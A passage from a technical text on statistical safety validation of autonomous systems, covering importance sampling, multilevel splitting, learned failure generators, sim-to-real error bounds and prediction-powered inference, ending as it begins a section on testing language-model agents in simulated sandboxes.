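which is already close to the truth. Eight rollouts of direct sampling would have an 85% chance of containing no collision at all.

### The ideal proposal

The best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every weight then equals *P*<sub>fail</sub>, and a single rollout gives the exact answer. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, show how to construct it step by step. If *v*(*s*) is the probability of failing from state *s*, the proposal draws each disturbance with probability

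*d*(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′)/*v*(*s*),

where *s*′ is the state that the disturbance leads to. In the small example, *v* is 0.0199 at the start and 0.01 after a correct first reading. The ideal proposal makes the first reading wrong with probability 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. If the first reading is correct, it makes the second one wrong every time.

The rollouts would be unnecessary if *v* were known exactly, but a rough estimate of *v* can still provide a good proposal, and the weights correct for its errors. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer calculated *v* on a grid for pairs of cars at a junction. For a scene with five cars, where a grid would be far too large, they used a neural network to combine the solutions for the pairs.

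*Policy Validation* applies importance sampling to the optimised aircraft policy, starting 20 seconds before the aircraft meet. Dynamic programming gave an approximate collision probability for each starting altitude and vertical rate, and starting states were sampled in proportion to that probability. Importance sampling produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 for direct sampling. Both methods settled on the same estimate by 50,000 samples, so the 939 collisions had an average weight of about a quarter. Importance sampling came close to the final estimate within 10,000 samples.

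The gain is modest, partly because collisions were already fairly common from so close and partly because the proposal did not change the gusts. Changing the gusts as well would produce more collisions, but it would also multiply the weight by another factor each second. Suppose a proposal doubles the probability of an upward gust to 0.5 and halves the probability of no gust to 0.25. The factor is 0.5 for each upward gust and 2 for each second with no gust. Over forty seconds, the weight can range from about a trillionth to about a trillion, and a single rollout with a very large weight can dominate the estimate. Long rollouts therefore need a proposal that changes the disturbances only where the change matters.

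### Proposals that improve as they go

A tester who cannot calculate a good proposal in advance can learn one from the rollouts. The *cross-entropy method* does this in rounds:

1. Draw rollouts from the current proposal, starting with the ordinary disturbance model.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, for example the tenth with the lowest robustness.
3. Adjust the proposal to make those disturbances more probable, using the weights to allow for how the rollouts were drawn.
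4. Repeat until failures are common, then calculate the weighted estimate.

The method needs a graded score to identify which passing rollouts came close to failing. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) introduces an alternative that needs only a pass or fail result. This alternative fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the failure probability for any input, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then alternates between testing where the surrogate is most uncertain, testing along the predicted boundary between passes and failures, and sampling likely inputs from the regions where the surrogate predicts failure.

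The team used it on a neural network that detects runways in camera images. A simulator generated each image from two inputs, the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach. The results supplemented the evidence for an FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The final estimate comes from the surrogate, so it omits any failure region that the surrogate has smoothed over. The method also suits problems with a few inputs better than problems with forty seconds of gusts, because the computation needed to fit this kind of surrogate rises with the cube of the number of tests.

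### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. To collide, two aircraft must first come within 400 m vertically, then 250 m, and so on down to 50 m. The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities, each of which a tester can estimate from a manageable number of rollouts. With invented numbers and 1,000 rollouts per level:

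| Level reached | Starting from | Rollouts that reach it | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 400 m | any encounter | 120 | 0.12 |
| Within 250 m | within 400 m | 100 | 0.10 |
| Within 150 m | within 250 m | 150 | 0.15 |
| Within 90 m | within 150 m | 80 | 0.08 |
| Within 50 m | within 90 m | 200 | 0.20 |

0.12 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.0000288

The 5,000 rollouts give an estimate of about 2.9 failures per 100,000 encounters. Direct sampling with the same number of rollouts would probably find no failures. If all the rollouts were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 19%, and direct sampling would need more than 900,000 rollouts to match it.

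The 1,000 rollouts for the second level are not fully independent. The tester creates them by copying the 120 rollouts that came within 400 m of the intruder, making small random changes to their disturbances and rerunning them. The tester accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the rollouts within 400 m and in proportion to their true probabilities. If the changes are too small, the new rollouts remain near-copies of the original 120. If all of those passed above the intruder, collisions from below may never appear.

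### Gains from 2020 to 2024

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard levels with a penalty that gradually tightens around the failures. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score to find which small changes to the disturbances make the outcome worse. A neural network reshapes the samples between stages so that each stage overlaps more with the next.

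They compared it with direct sampling and multilevel splitting. Each method used the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 for the hardest thresholds. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the mean-square errors they report.

| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
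| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing policy 1 | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy 2 | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill-climbing task, splitting did worse than direct sampling. The failures filled an irregular, sharply curved region, so small random changes explored it poorly. Other researchers had formally verified the controller for cars that start at rest, but Sinha and colleagues produced the failures by giving the car a tiny initial speed.

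The two racing policies had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, so the averages did not show that one failed badly about two and a half times as often as the other. The method needs gradients, so it drops part of the black-box assumption. The racing simulator did not provide gradients, so the team estimated them from a surrogate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Most moments of a drive are harmless, and learning from all of them would obscure the few that matter, so the training removed the harmless moments and joined the critical ones together. The simulated drivers learned when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one to make, and reweighting kept the crash-rate estimate unbiased. Because these drivers otherwise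 behave normally, most factors in the weight are 1, which limits how much the weight varies over a long drive.

Feng and colleagues report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. At the upper figure, a test that would take 100 million miles takes 1,000. The team also tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic.

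In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues published a method whose proposal distribution depends on the system's state. At each step, a neural network maps the current state to the distribution from which the next disturbance is drawn. The disturbances can therefore push a pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans. The team ran ten trials per system, with 50,000 rollouts each, and measured the average error relative to the true failure probability.

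| System | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" probabilities came from 10 million direct rollouts. The pendulum fails about twice in 100,000 rollouts, so its reference probability rests on only about 196 failures and has an uncertainty of about 7%. An error of 6% is within that uncertainty, so this comparison could not establish a smaller one.

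The learned proposal also helps explain the failures. In the F-16 simulations, it distorted the roll angle reading just before the controller was due to pull up. This delayed the manoeuvre, so the aircraft hit the ground more often.

### Generators of failures in 2025 and 2026

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps, as in image generators. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one to generate disturbance sequences that should result in a requested robustness. The algorithm repeatedly runs the generated disturbances in the simulator, trains the model on the results and lowers the requested robustness, until the model produces failures. Training can start without any examples of failures.

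*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applies a diffusion model to a four-way intersection. Given any starting arrangement of traffic, the model generates varied ways the car under test could fail. It needs no outside data or knowledge of the car's software, and it runs on modest hardware. An engineer can use such a model to collect hundreds of different failures and sort them into kinds, whereas adaptive stress testing might return many versions of the same failure.

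To estimate the probability of failure from generated failures, the tester also needs *q*(τ), the probability that the generator would produce each one. Diffusion models do not readily supply it, but *normalizing flows* do because they transform simple random numbers through a chain of reversible functions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains several flows at once and penalises them for overlapping, so that they spread out over different failure regions. The tester does not need to know how many regions there are. The method calculates the final weights from the mixture of all the flows, so a sample that one flow rarely produces does not get a huge weight if another flow produces it often.

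Researchers have also begun to use these methods on language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that errors on nearly solved benchmarks cluster in certain parts of the question space, and uses the cross-entropy method to sample those parts more often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model produces rare outputs such as harmful text. It aims for a proposal distribution that makes all of these outputs more likely by a similar factor, because one that raises the probability of only some of them can give a badly wrong estimate.

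### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The small altitude example shows how this happens. Suppose the tester knows only about errors in the first reading, so the proposal makes that reading wrong half the time but leaves the second wrong 1% of the time, as in operation. In 100 rollouts, about 50 end in a collision caused by the first reading, each with a weight of 0.02. There is a 61% chance that none of the 100 has an error in the second reading alone. In that case, the estimate is about 0.01, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.012, which excludes the true value of 0.0199.

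These results look sound because there are plenty of failures, the weights are equal and the interval is narrow. If a rollout does produce one of the missing collisions, its weight is 1.98 and the estimate triples to about 0.03. As long as the proposal can produce these collisions, the estimate is still correct on average, because the rare large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. If the proposal never makes the second reading wrong, the estimate stays at about 0.01 however many rollouts the tester runs.

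Delecki and colleagues observed this with the pendulum, which can fall to either side. The proposal from the cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. Direct sampling had larger errors, but its results varied enough to make it clear that they were unreliable. In the aircraft problem, the cross-entropy method favoured intruders that passed below.

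Underestimating the failure probability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate can get an unsafe system approved. Repeating the calculation does not help if every repetition starts from the same proposal distribution and misses the same failures.

### Diagnostics

A common check is the *effective sample size*, which shows how many equally weighted failures would be as informative as the ones observed:

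(Σ*w*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ*w*<sup>2</sup>

In the altitude example, 50 collisions with a weight of 0.02 each and one with a weight of 1.98 have an effective sample size of about 2.3, which correctly indicates that one rollout dominates the estimate. But if the collision with the large weight has not been sampled, the effective sample size is 50, so the check gives its best result when a kind of failure is missing from the sample.

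Testers can also average the weights of all rollouts, including passes. The average should be close to 1. If the proposal never produces a wrong second reading, the average tends towards 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the probability of the outcomes that the proposal cannot reach. With 100 rollouts, however, chance alone shifts the average by about 0.1. Detecting a missing failure with a probability of one in a million this way would take roughly a trillion rollouts.

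Sinha and colleagues can estimate their method's error from a single run by measuring how much each stage overlaps with the next. Their formula assumes that the samples cover each stage thoroughly. If the samples miss one of the failure regions, the overlap can still look good, and the error estimate will be too small.

Checks that bring in outside information are more useful. A tester can start the search from several very different proposals and see whether they find the same failures. If the problem is symmetric but the pendulum falls only to the left, or every intruder passes below, the search has probably missed some failures. The tester can also loosen the specification until failures are common enough to count directly, then compare that estimate with the one from the steered rollouts. A mismatch reveals a problem, though agreement at a miss distance of 300 m does not guarantee agreement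 at 50 m.

### Towards a guaranteed upper bound

A tester can limit the damage from a poor proposal by drawing a fixed share λ of the rollouts from the ordinary disturbance model. Statisticians call this a *defensive mixture*. Every trajectory is at least λ times as probable under this mixture as in operation, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1.

Limiting the importance weights makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for a set of starting states from which a system is supposed to stay safe. A surrogate model identifies the parts of the set where failures seem likely. The proposal distribution samples these parts more often, but includes some ordinary sampling to limit the weights. The bound still holds with the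 stated confidence if the surrogate is wrong.

The guarantee has a price. Suppose the learned part of the proposal completely misses one kind of failure. Only the ordinary share of the rollouts can reveal it, so if none does, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about

3/(λ*n*).

With a million rollouts and λ = 0.1, this bound is 3 in 100,000, the same as for 100,000 directly sampled rollouts. To show that no unknown kind of failure has a probability above one in a million, the tester would need 30 million rollouts, ten times as many as with direct sampling alone. Steering gives much more precise probability estimates for the failures it finds, but it does not make unknown failures easier to rule out.

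A tighter bound requires some knowledge of how the system behaves. Suppose engineers can show that a car which stops in time for an obstacle at one distance also stops for any obstacle further away, and at any lower speed. Each passing test then rules out failure in a whole range of situations. The tester can count every remaining situation as a failure and add up their probabilities. The total is an upper bound on the probability of failure, even if some failures haven't been found, and further tests can only lower it. But the engineers must be able to justify the assumption, which may not hold for a learned policy. Such a policy may brake for a pedestrian at 20 m and fail to brake for the same pedestrian at 30 m.

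## When simulated results carry over to the real world

A simulator and the real world each define a probability distribution over trajectories. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Failure is an event, so if this distance is at most *e*,

*P*<sub>real</sub>(failure) ≤ *P*<sub>sim</sub>(failure) + *e*.

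Suppose a policy fails in one in a million simulated rollouts, and *e*, the most by which the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one, is one in a thousand. The real failure probability could then be as high as 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001, so the tester cannot claim a failure probability below about one in a thousand. A policy that fails in one in a billion simulated rollouts would get practically the same guarantee. Running more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of the simulated failure probability but does not reduce *e*.

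Small errors can also add up over a rollout. If every step of the simulator is within a distance ε of reality, whatever the current state, then trajectories of *T* steps can differ by up to

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>,

which is roughly *T*ε when that product is small. A driving simulator with ten steps per second takes 600 steps to simulate a minute. With an error of one in a thousand per step, *e* could be as high as 0.45. To keep *e* below one in a thousand for that minute, the error per step would have to be below about 1.7 in a million.

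The bound describes the worst case and is often far too pessimistic. In the aircraft example, upward and downward gusts each have a simulated probability of 0.25 per second. If the real probabilities are both 0.255, the error per step is 0.01, and over forty seconds the bound on *e* is 0.33. But the standard deviation of the real gusts would be only about 1% higher, which could not add 33 percentage points to the collision rate. A simulator without randomness that puts every aircraft one millimetre too high has an *e* of 1, because none of its trajectories exactly matches a real one.

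### Allowing for a shift in the results

Vincent and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the costs of the trajectories. They use the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest amount by which the simulator overstates the probability that the cost stays below some level. For pass or fail results, this is the amount by which the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one. They call the largest allowed distance α.

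A tester who ignores the difference between simulated and real failure rates can overestimate their confidence in a result. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of simulated rollouts and 15% of real ones, and the tester calculates a 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 100 simulated rollouts. The limit reaches 15% only if nine or more rollouts fail, which has a probability of 68%. The tester therefore has 68% confidence but believes it is 95%. More simulated rollouts make this worse, because with 10,000 the limit would be about 10.5% and would almost never reach the real rate of 15%.

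The tester can restore the confidence by widening the bounds:

- For a failure probability, add α to the upper limit.
- For a value at risk, use a higher level. With α = 0.04, the tester bounds the 95% level by using the bound for the 99% level, which raises the minimum number of rollouts from 59 to 299.
- For an average cost, replace a larger share of the lowest costs with the maximum. With 10,000 rollouts and α = 0.05, the share rises from 1.2% to 6.2%.

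Vincent and colleagues tested the widened limits on a simulated four-legged robot, with allowances (α) of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. They shifted the robot's failure probability by changing how much its starting state varied. Whenever the shift was within the allowance, the limit held at least as often as guaranteed. "Reality" in this test was the same simulator with a different setting, so the team could measure the shift exactly. They acknowledge that choosing α for a real system may be difficult. For a failure probability, α is the gap between simulation and reality, which the tester does not know.

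### Changing the model on purpose

Engineers can get some idea of how far simulated results might differ from real ones by changing the simulator and seeing how much the results change. *Policy Validation* does this with the optimised aircraft policy, which was computed for a vertical acceleration limit of 1 m/s². When the simulator's limit was 0.25 m/s², the policy did badly from some starting states because the aircraft took longer to reach the advised vertical rate. When the limit was 1.25 m/s², the policy was slightly safer than at 1 m/s².

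A short calculation shows why the two changes have such different effects. Suppose there are no gusts and our aircraft is flying level at the intruder's altitude. Fifteen seconds before they would meet, our aircraft starts to climb at 5 m/s.

| Acceleration limit | Time to reach 5 m/s | Separation after 15 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s² | 20 s | 28 m | collision |
| 1 m/s² | 5 s | 62.5 m | pass |
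| 1.25 m/s² | 4 s | 65 m | pass |

A faster response adds only 2.5 m, because the aircraft spends most of the 15 seconds at its full climb rate anyway, while a slow response loses more than 34 m. Engineers who are unsure of the limit should therefore assume a low value, and measuring it on the real aircraft is worthwhile.

Changing one quantity at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In the same encounter, lowering the acceleration limit from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s² gives a separation of 59 m, and delaying only the pilot's response by two seconds gives 52.5 m. Both cases pass, but the two changes together leave the aircraft 49 m apart, which counts as a collision.

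If a policy proves too sensitive to changes in the model, engineers can compute a new one with *robust dynamic programming*. This method uses several models instead of one and, in each state, picks the action with the best worst-case result across them. *Policy Validation* also recommends computing the policy with a fairly simple model and testing it in a model as detailed as the engineers can justify. A policy computed with a simple model is often less sensitive to changes in the test model.

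Sensitivity analysis covers only errors that the simulator has a setting for. If the simulator has no model of the turbulent wake behind a large aircraft, engineers cannot adjust its settings to find out how much wakes matter.

### Comparing real and simulated trials

Testers need real trials to measure the gap between simulated and real results. In a *paired trial*, they run the policy on real hardware, run it again in the simulator from the same starting situation, and compare the two scores. For a car, they can reconstruct a recorded drive in the simulator and run the driving software there.

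Researchers often summarise the agreement between simulated and real results as a correlation. They can calculate it across several policies, using each policy's simulated and real success rates, or across individual trials of a single policy, to see whether the simulator predicts which trials succeed.

Neither correlation shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. Suppose three policies fail in 1, 2 and 3 of every 1,000 simulated rollouts, and in 10, 20 and 30 of every 1,000 real trials. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and its failure rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, but they are ten times too low. It would be good enough for deciding which policy to develop further, but a safety case that relied on its failure rates would be dangerously misleading. Google DeepMind's video simulator had a milder form of this problem. It ranked robot policies well but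 underestimated their success rates.

A simulator can get the average success rate exactly right without predicting individual trials. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time from every starting position, and disturbances too small to measure determine whether each trial succeeds. In a perfect simulator, the robot would also succeed 70% of the time, but the disturbances in each trial would be different. If each real trial were paired with a simulated one from the same starting position, the results would agree in only 58% of pairs and have a correlation of zero.

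Small samples make both kinds of comparison unreliable. If one policy beats another by 18 percentage points over 20 trials each, there is still more than a one in ten chance that it is the worse policy, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them. So when a simulator ranks policies differently from real trials, the real ranking may be wrong.

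More simulated runs make the estimate of a policy's success rate more precise in simulation, but not on the real robot. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first tested each policy in simulation from the same starting states as on the real robot, which left wide confidence intervals. With 200 random starting states in simulation, the intervals narrowed and the correlation estimates became more stable. The real success rates were still estimated from the original number of hardware trials.

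Estimating correlations between individual trials takes even more data. If 60 pairs of trials have a correlation of 0.59, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.73. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two such correlations apart.

### Correcting the simulated average

Badithela and colleagues use paired trials to correct the simulator's average instead of just judging it. Their method, SureSim, is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. Astronomers, for instance, can label a small number of galaxy images by hand and let a computer label the rest. In SureSim, the real trials are the reliable measurements and the simulated ones are the predictions:

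1. Draw a large number of situations from the distribution of interest, such as objects and their positions on a table.
2. Run the policy in simulation on all of them.
3. Choose a small number of the situations at random, and run the policy on the real robot in those as well.
4. For each pair, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction.
5. Add the correction to the average of all the simulated scores.

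With *n* paired situations and *N* further ones that are only simulated, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>pairs</sub> (*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub>) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ<sub>all</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>,

where *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the real score and *f*<sub>i</sub> the simulated one. If the simulator is always 10 points too optimistic, the correction removes the 10 points. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it less precise.

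Suppose a tester runs 20 paired trials, and consider two simulators that could have produced the simulated half.

| Result of the pair | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 14 | 11 |
| Only the real trial succeeds | 0 | 3 |
| Only the simulated trial succeeds | 2 | 5 |
| Both fail | 4 | 1 |

With either simulator, 14 of 20 real trials (70%) and 16 of 20 simulated ones (80%) succeed, so the correction is −10 points. The tester then runs 1,000 more simulations, and 780 succeed. The average of all the simulated scores is 78%, and applying the correction gives an estimated real success rate of 68%.

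The two simulators differ greatly in precision, though. The 20 real trials alone would give a standard error of about 10 points. Simulator A reduces it to about 7, which would otherwise take about 45 real trials. Simulator B increases it to about 14, so the tester would do better to ignore that simulator. Simulation helps only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores do. The real scores have a variance of 0.21, while the differences have a variance of 0.09 for simulator A and 0.39 for simulator B.

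### What SureSim saved on a real robot

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they used up to 2,100 objects from an existing library. The robot received partial credit if it grasped the object but failed to place it correctly.

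To make the pairs agree better, the real and simulated policies used the same random seed, and each simulated score was an average over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting position. Averaging removes much of the luck from the simulated score, but luck still affects the real trial.

The tests covered a policy trained to pick up only a tomato and π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose robot policy fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs and 90% confidence intervals.

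| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the first test, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.160. This saved fewer hardware trials than the nearly half that the variances alone would suggest, probably because an interval guaranteed to hold for small samples has to allow for large differences that have not yet appeared. Extra simulations cannot make up for this. When the team reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 simulations for π<sub>0</sub>, the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 pairs.

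In the third test, individual real and simulated results differed too much for the simulator to help, although the averages were close, at 0.98 for the real robot and 0.93 in simulation. The real robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict its few failures.

The method also assumes that the paired and simulated-only situations come from the same distribution. In the second test, π<sub>0</sub> had an average simulated score of 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. This difference lowers the final estimate from the real-world average of about 0.825 to about 0.778. If the library objects are harder to pick up than toy kitchen items, that difficulty, rather than the gap between simulation and reality, explains the drop.

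### Control variates for driving data

SureSim adds the full difference between real and simulated scores. A *control variate* method first multiplies the simulated scores by a factor β, chosen according to how well they predict the real scores. If the simulated scores don't predict the real ones, β is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the real trials. This would protect the tester from simulator B in the example above.

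Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this method to driving. With the best β, *n* pairs and *k* further simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × [1 − (*k*/(*k* + *n*)) ρ²] × (variance of real scores),

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

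The team used a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. For driving through intersections, they had 138 real recordings, each paired with a simulation, and 781 further simulations. In each, they measured the closest distance between the car and another vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 recordings for the same precision. Part of the correlation may come from the scene itself, since the reconstruction puts the other vehicles where they really were.

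On a four-legged robot, the same method helped very little. In 200 paired trials of how closely the robot followed commanded velocities, the simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but left only 150 pairs for the estimate. The estimate's variance was about 6% lower than with all 200 real trials and no simulator.

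Badithela and colleagues warn that the control variate intervals can be too narrow. The tester has to estimate the variance from a few pairs, and if that estimate is too low, the interval contains the true average less often than it should. In their tests, the problem seemed to get worse as they added simulations. SureSim's intervals are wider in some cases but are valid for any sample size.

### Three sets of twenty trials

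*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned prediction-powered inference into a protocol that different laboratories can share. Its platform sets the distribution of object positions and randomly selects which positions to use in real trials, so a laboratory cannot pick easy ones. Researchers scan their workspace with a phone, and the software builds a simulated copy from the scan.

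The team tested two versions of π<sub>0</sub> on grasping an E-shaped block. They ran 1,000 simulations and three separate sets of 20 paired trials for each policy, plus 300 real trials as a reference.

| Policy | 20 real trials only | Corrected estimates | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

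The corrected estimates vary much less. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, their standard deviation is 2.6 points, compared with 11.5 for the real trials alone.

However, the individual pairs give little reason to expect such an improvement. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, the real and simulated results disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs, so the variance of the differences is about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results. For π<sub>0</sub>, the variances are 0.25 and 0.24. Under Badithela and colleagues' rule, the correction should make both estimates slightly less precise. Over many sets of 20 pairs, the corrected estimates for π<sub>0.5</sub> would have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, compared with 10.4 for real trials alone. The close agreement between these three sets is probably due in large part to luck.

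The simulator did fairly well without any correction. Its uncorrected success rates, calculated backwards from the published estimates, were about 61% for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 57% for π<sub>0</sub>, both within about 4 points of the reference. The laboratory could not have known they were this close without the 300 real trials.

### Methods that do not need pairs

Paired real and simulated trials are often unavailable. For example, a company may have real data from last year's driving software and simulations of this year's, or recordings from a city it has not modelled. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on such mixed data to predict the real score of each situation. They then correct the network's average with real trials not used in training, much as SureSim corrects a simulator. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot manipulation.

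*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that uses simulators only to place bets on real trials. It works like the sequential test for comparing two policies, but with a separate gambler for every possible value of the real success rate. Each gambler bets on each trial before it happens. If the value being tested is 50% and the simulators predict 80%, the gambler might bet on success, so that a success multiplies the money by 1.5 and a failure by 0.5. If the money reaches 20 times the starting amount, the tester rules out 50%. The values not ruled out form a 95% interval for the real success rate.

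A bad simulator leads to bad bets, so the gambler takes longer to rule out wrong values and the interval stays wide. The interval is still valid because only real trials change the gambler's money. The method can use hundreds of simulators at once and gives more weight to those that have predicted the real results well so far.

Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with 30 or fewer real trials and 10% with 10 or fewer. In most of their tests, however, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions with various averages and variances, not models of the robot. Only one test, of a humanoid robot following joystick commands, also used three versions of a physics simulator. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a good range of guesses about the result, which does not require simulating the robot.

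### Why rare failures are harder to correct

Paired trials work best when every trial provides some information. If a robot's scores range from 0 to 1, even 20 pairs show roughly how far off the simulator is. But if a car crashes in 1 in 1,000 drives, 100 paired drives have a 90% chance of including no real crash. If the simulated drives have no crashes either, every difference is zero and the simulator appears perfect.

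The limits of this evidence follow from a simple inequality. Every real failure either also happens in the paired simulation or does not, so

*P*<sub>real</sub>(failure) ≤ *P*<sub>sim</sub>(failure) + *P*(real trial fails and simulated trial passes).

The last term has the same role as *e* in the first bound, but the tester can estimate it by counting. If no such case appears in *n* randomly drawn pairs, the 95% upper limit on the term is about 3/*n*. With 300 pairs, the limit is 1%, however many simulations the tester runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million pairs with no such case. The same number of real trials without a failure would support an equally low limit on the failure rate without any simulator.

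Testers can use real trials more efficiently by replaying simulated failures on a test track. If 12 of 30 randomly chosen simulated failures also happen on the track, the real probability of those failures may be closer to 40% of the simulated estimate. But this only removes false alarms, because a hazard that the simulator leaves out never produces a simulated failure to replay.

Luo, Yang and colleagues state that their method covers average performance and that validation also needs to measure rare, severe outcomes. Averaging a continuous measure, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, does not show how often a car crashes. They estimated an average of about 10 (presumably metres) at intersections, and a car could have that average whether it crashed once in a thousand drives or once in a million.

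Companies' real-world data can also violate the assumptions behind these methods. Test drivers often record in places where something interesting is likely to happen, so an average over their recordings, even a corrected one, applies only to those places.

### Formal credibility assessments

Because a few hundred comparisons cannot settle the matter, formal assessments also examine how a team built and used its simulator. NASA's standard for models and simulations, which it developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, originally rated a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors:

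- verification, meaning whether the program solves its equations correctly;
- validation, meaning how well its results agree with measurements;
- the quality of the input data;
- how well the team knows the uncertainty of the results;
- how sensitive the results are to changes in the model;
- whether people have used the simulation successfully before for similar purposes;
- how the team manages changes to it;
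- the qualifications of the people who build and run it.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a similar assessment. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show what its tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle and the conditions it will drive in.

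These assessments can catch problems that paired trials miss, such as a tyre model based on data from a different tyre. They do not produce a value for *e* or α, so an assessor still has to judge how small a failure probability the simulator can support. That judgement also depends on the intended use. Braking tests on dry roads may show that a simulator predicts stopping distances to within a metre, but they provide little evidence about its predictions for wet roads.

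## Simulated tools and users for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, either messages to a person or calls to software tools, for example to cancel an order or edit a file. To test such an agent, engineers simulate its environment in software. The environment usually includes a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the databases and programs the agent would use, and often a second language model that plays a customer. The agent's sensor is whatever text or screen content reaches it, such as a customer's message or the output of a tool. The specification is either a program that checks the final state of the sandbox or a *grader*, usually another language model, that reads the trajectory and judges it.

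Writing a working copy of every tool takes a lot of programming. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided this in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* by having a language model play the tools. When the agent calls a tool, this second model generates a plausible result. Testers can then let the agent attempt dangerous actions without risking a real account or server. However, no program tracks the true state, so the second model's output may show a file as deleted and then list it again three steps later. Many later benchmarks keep the state in an ordinary database and use a language model only to play the customer the agent is helping.

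### A phone-support task, step by step

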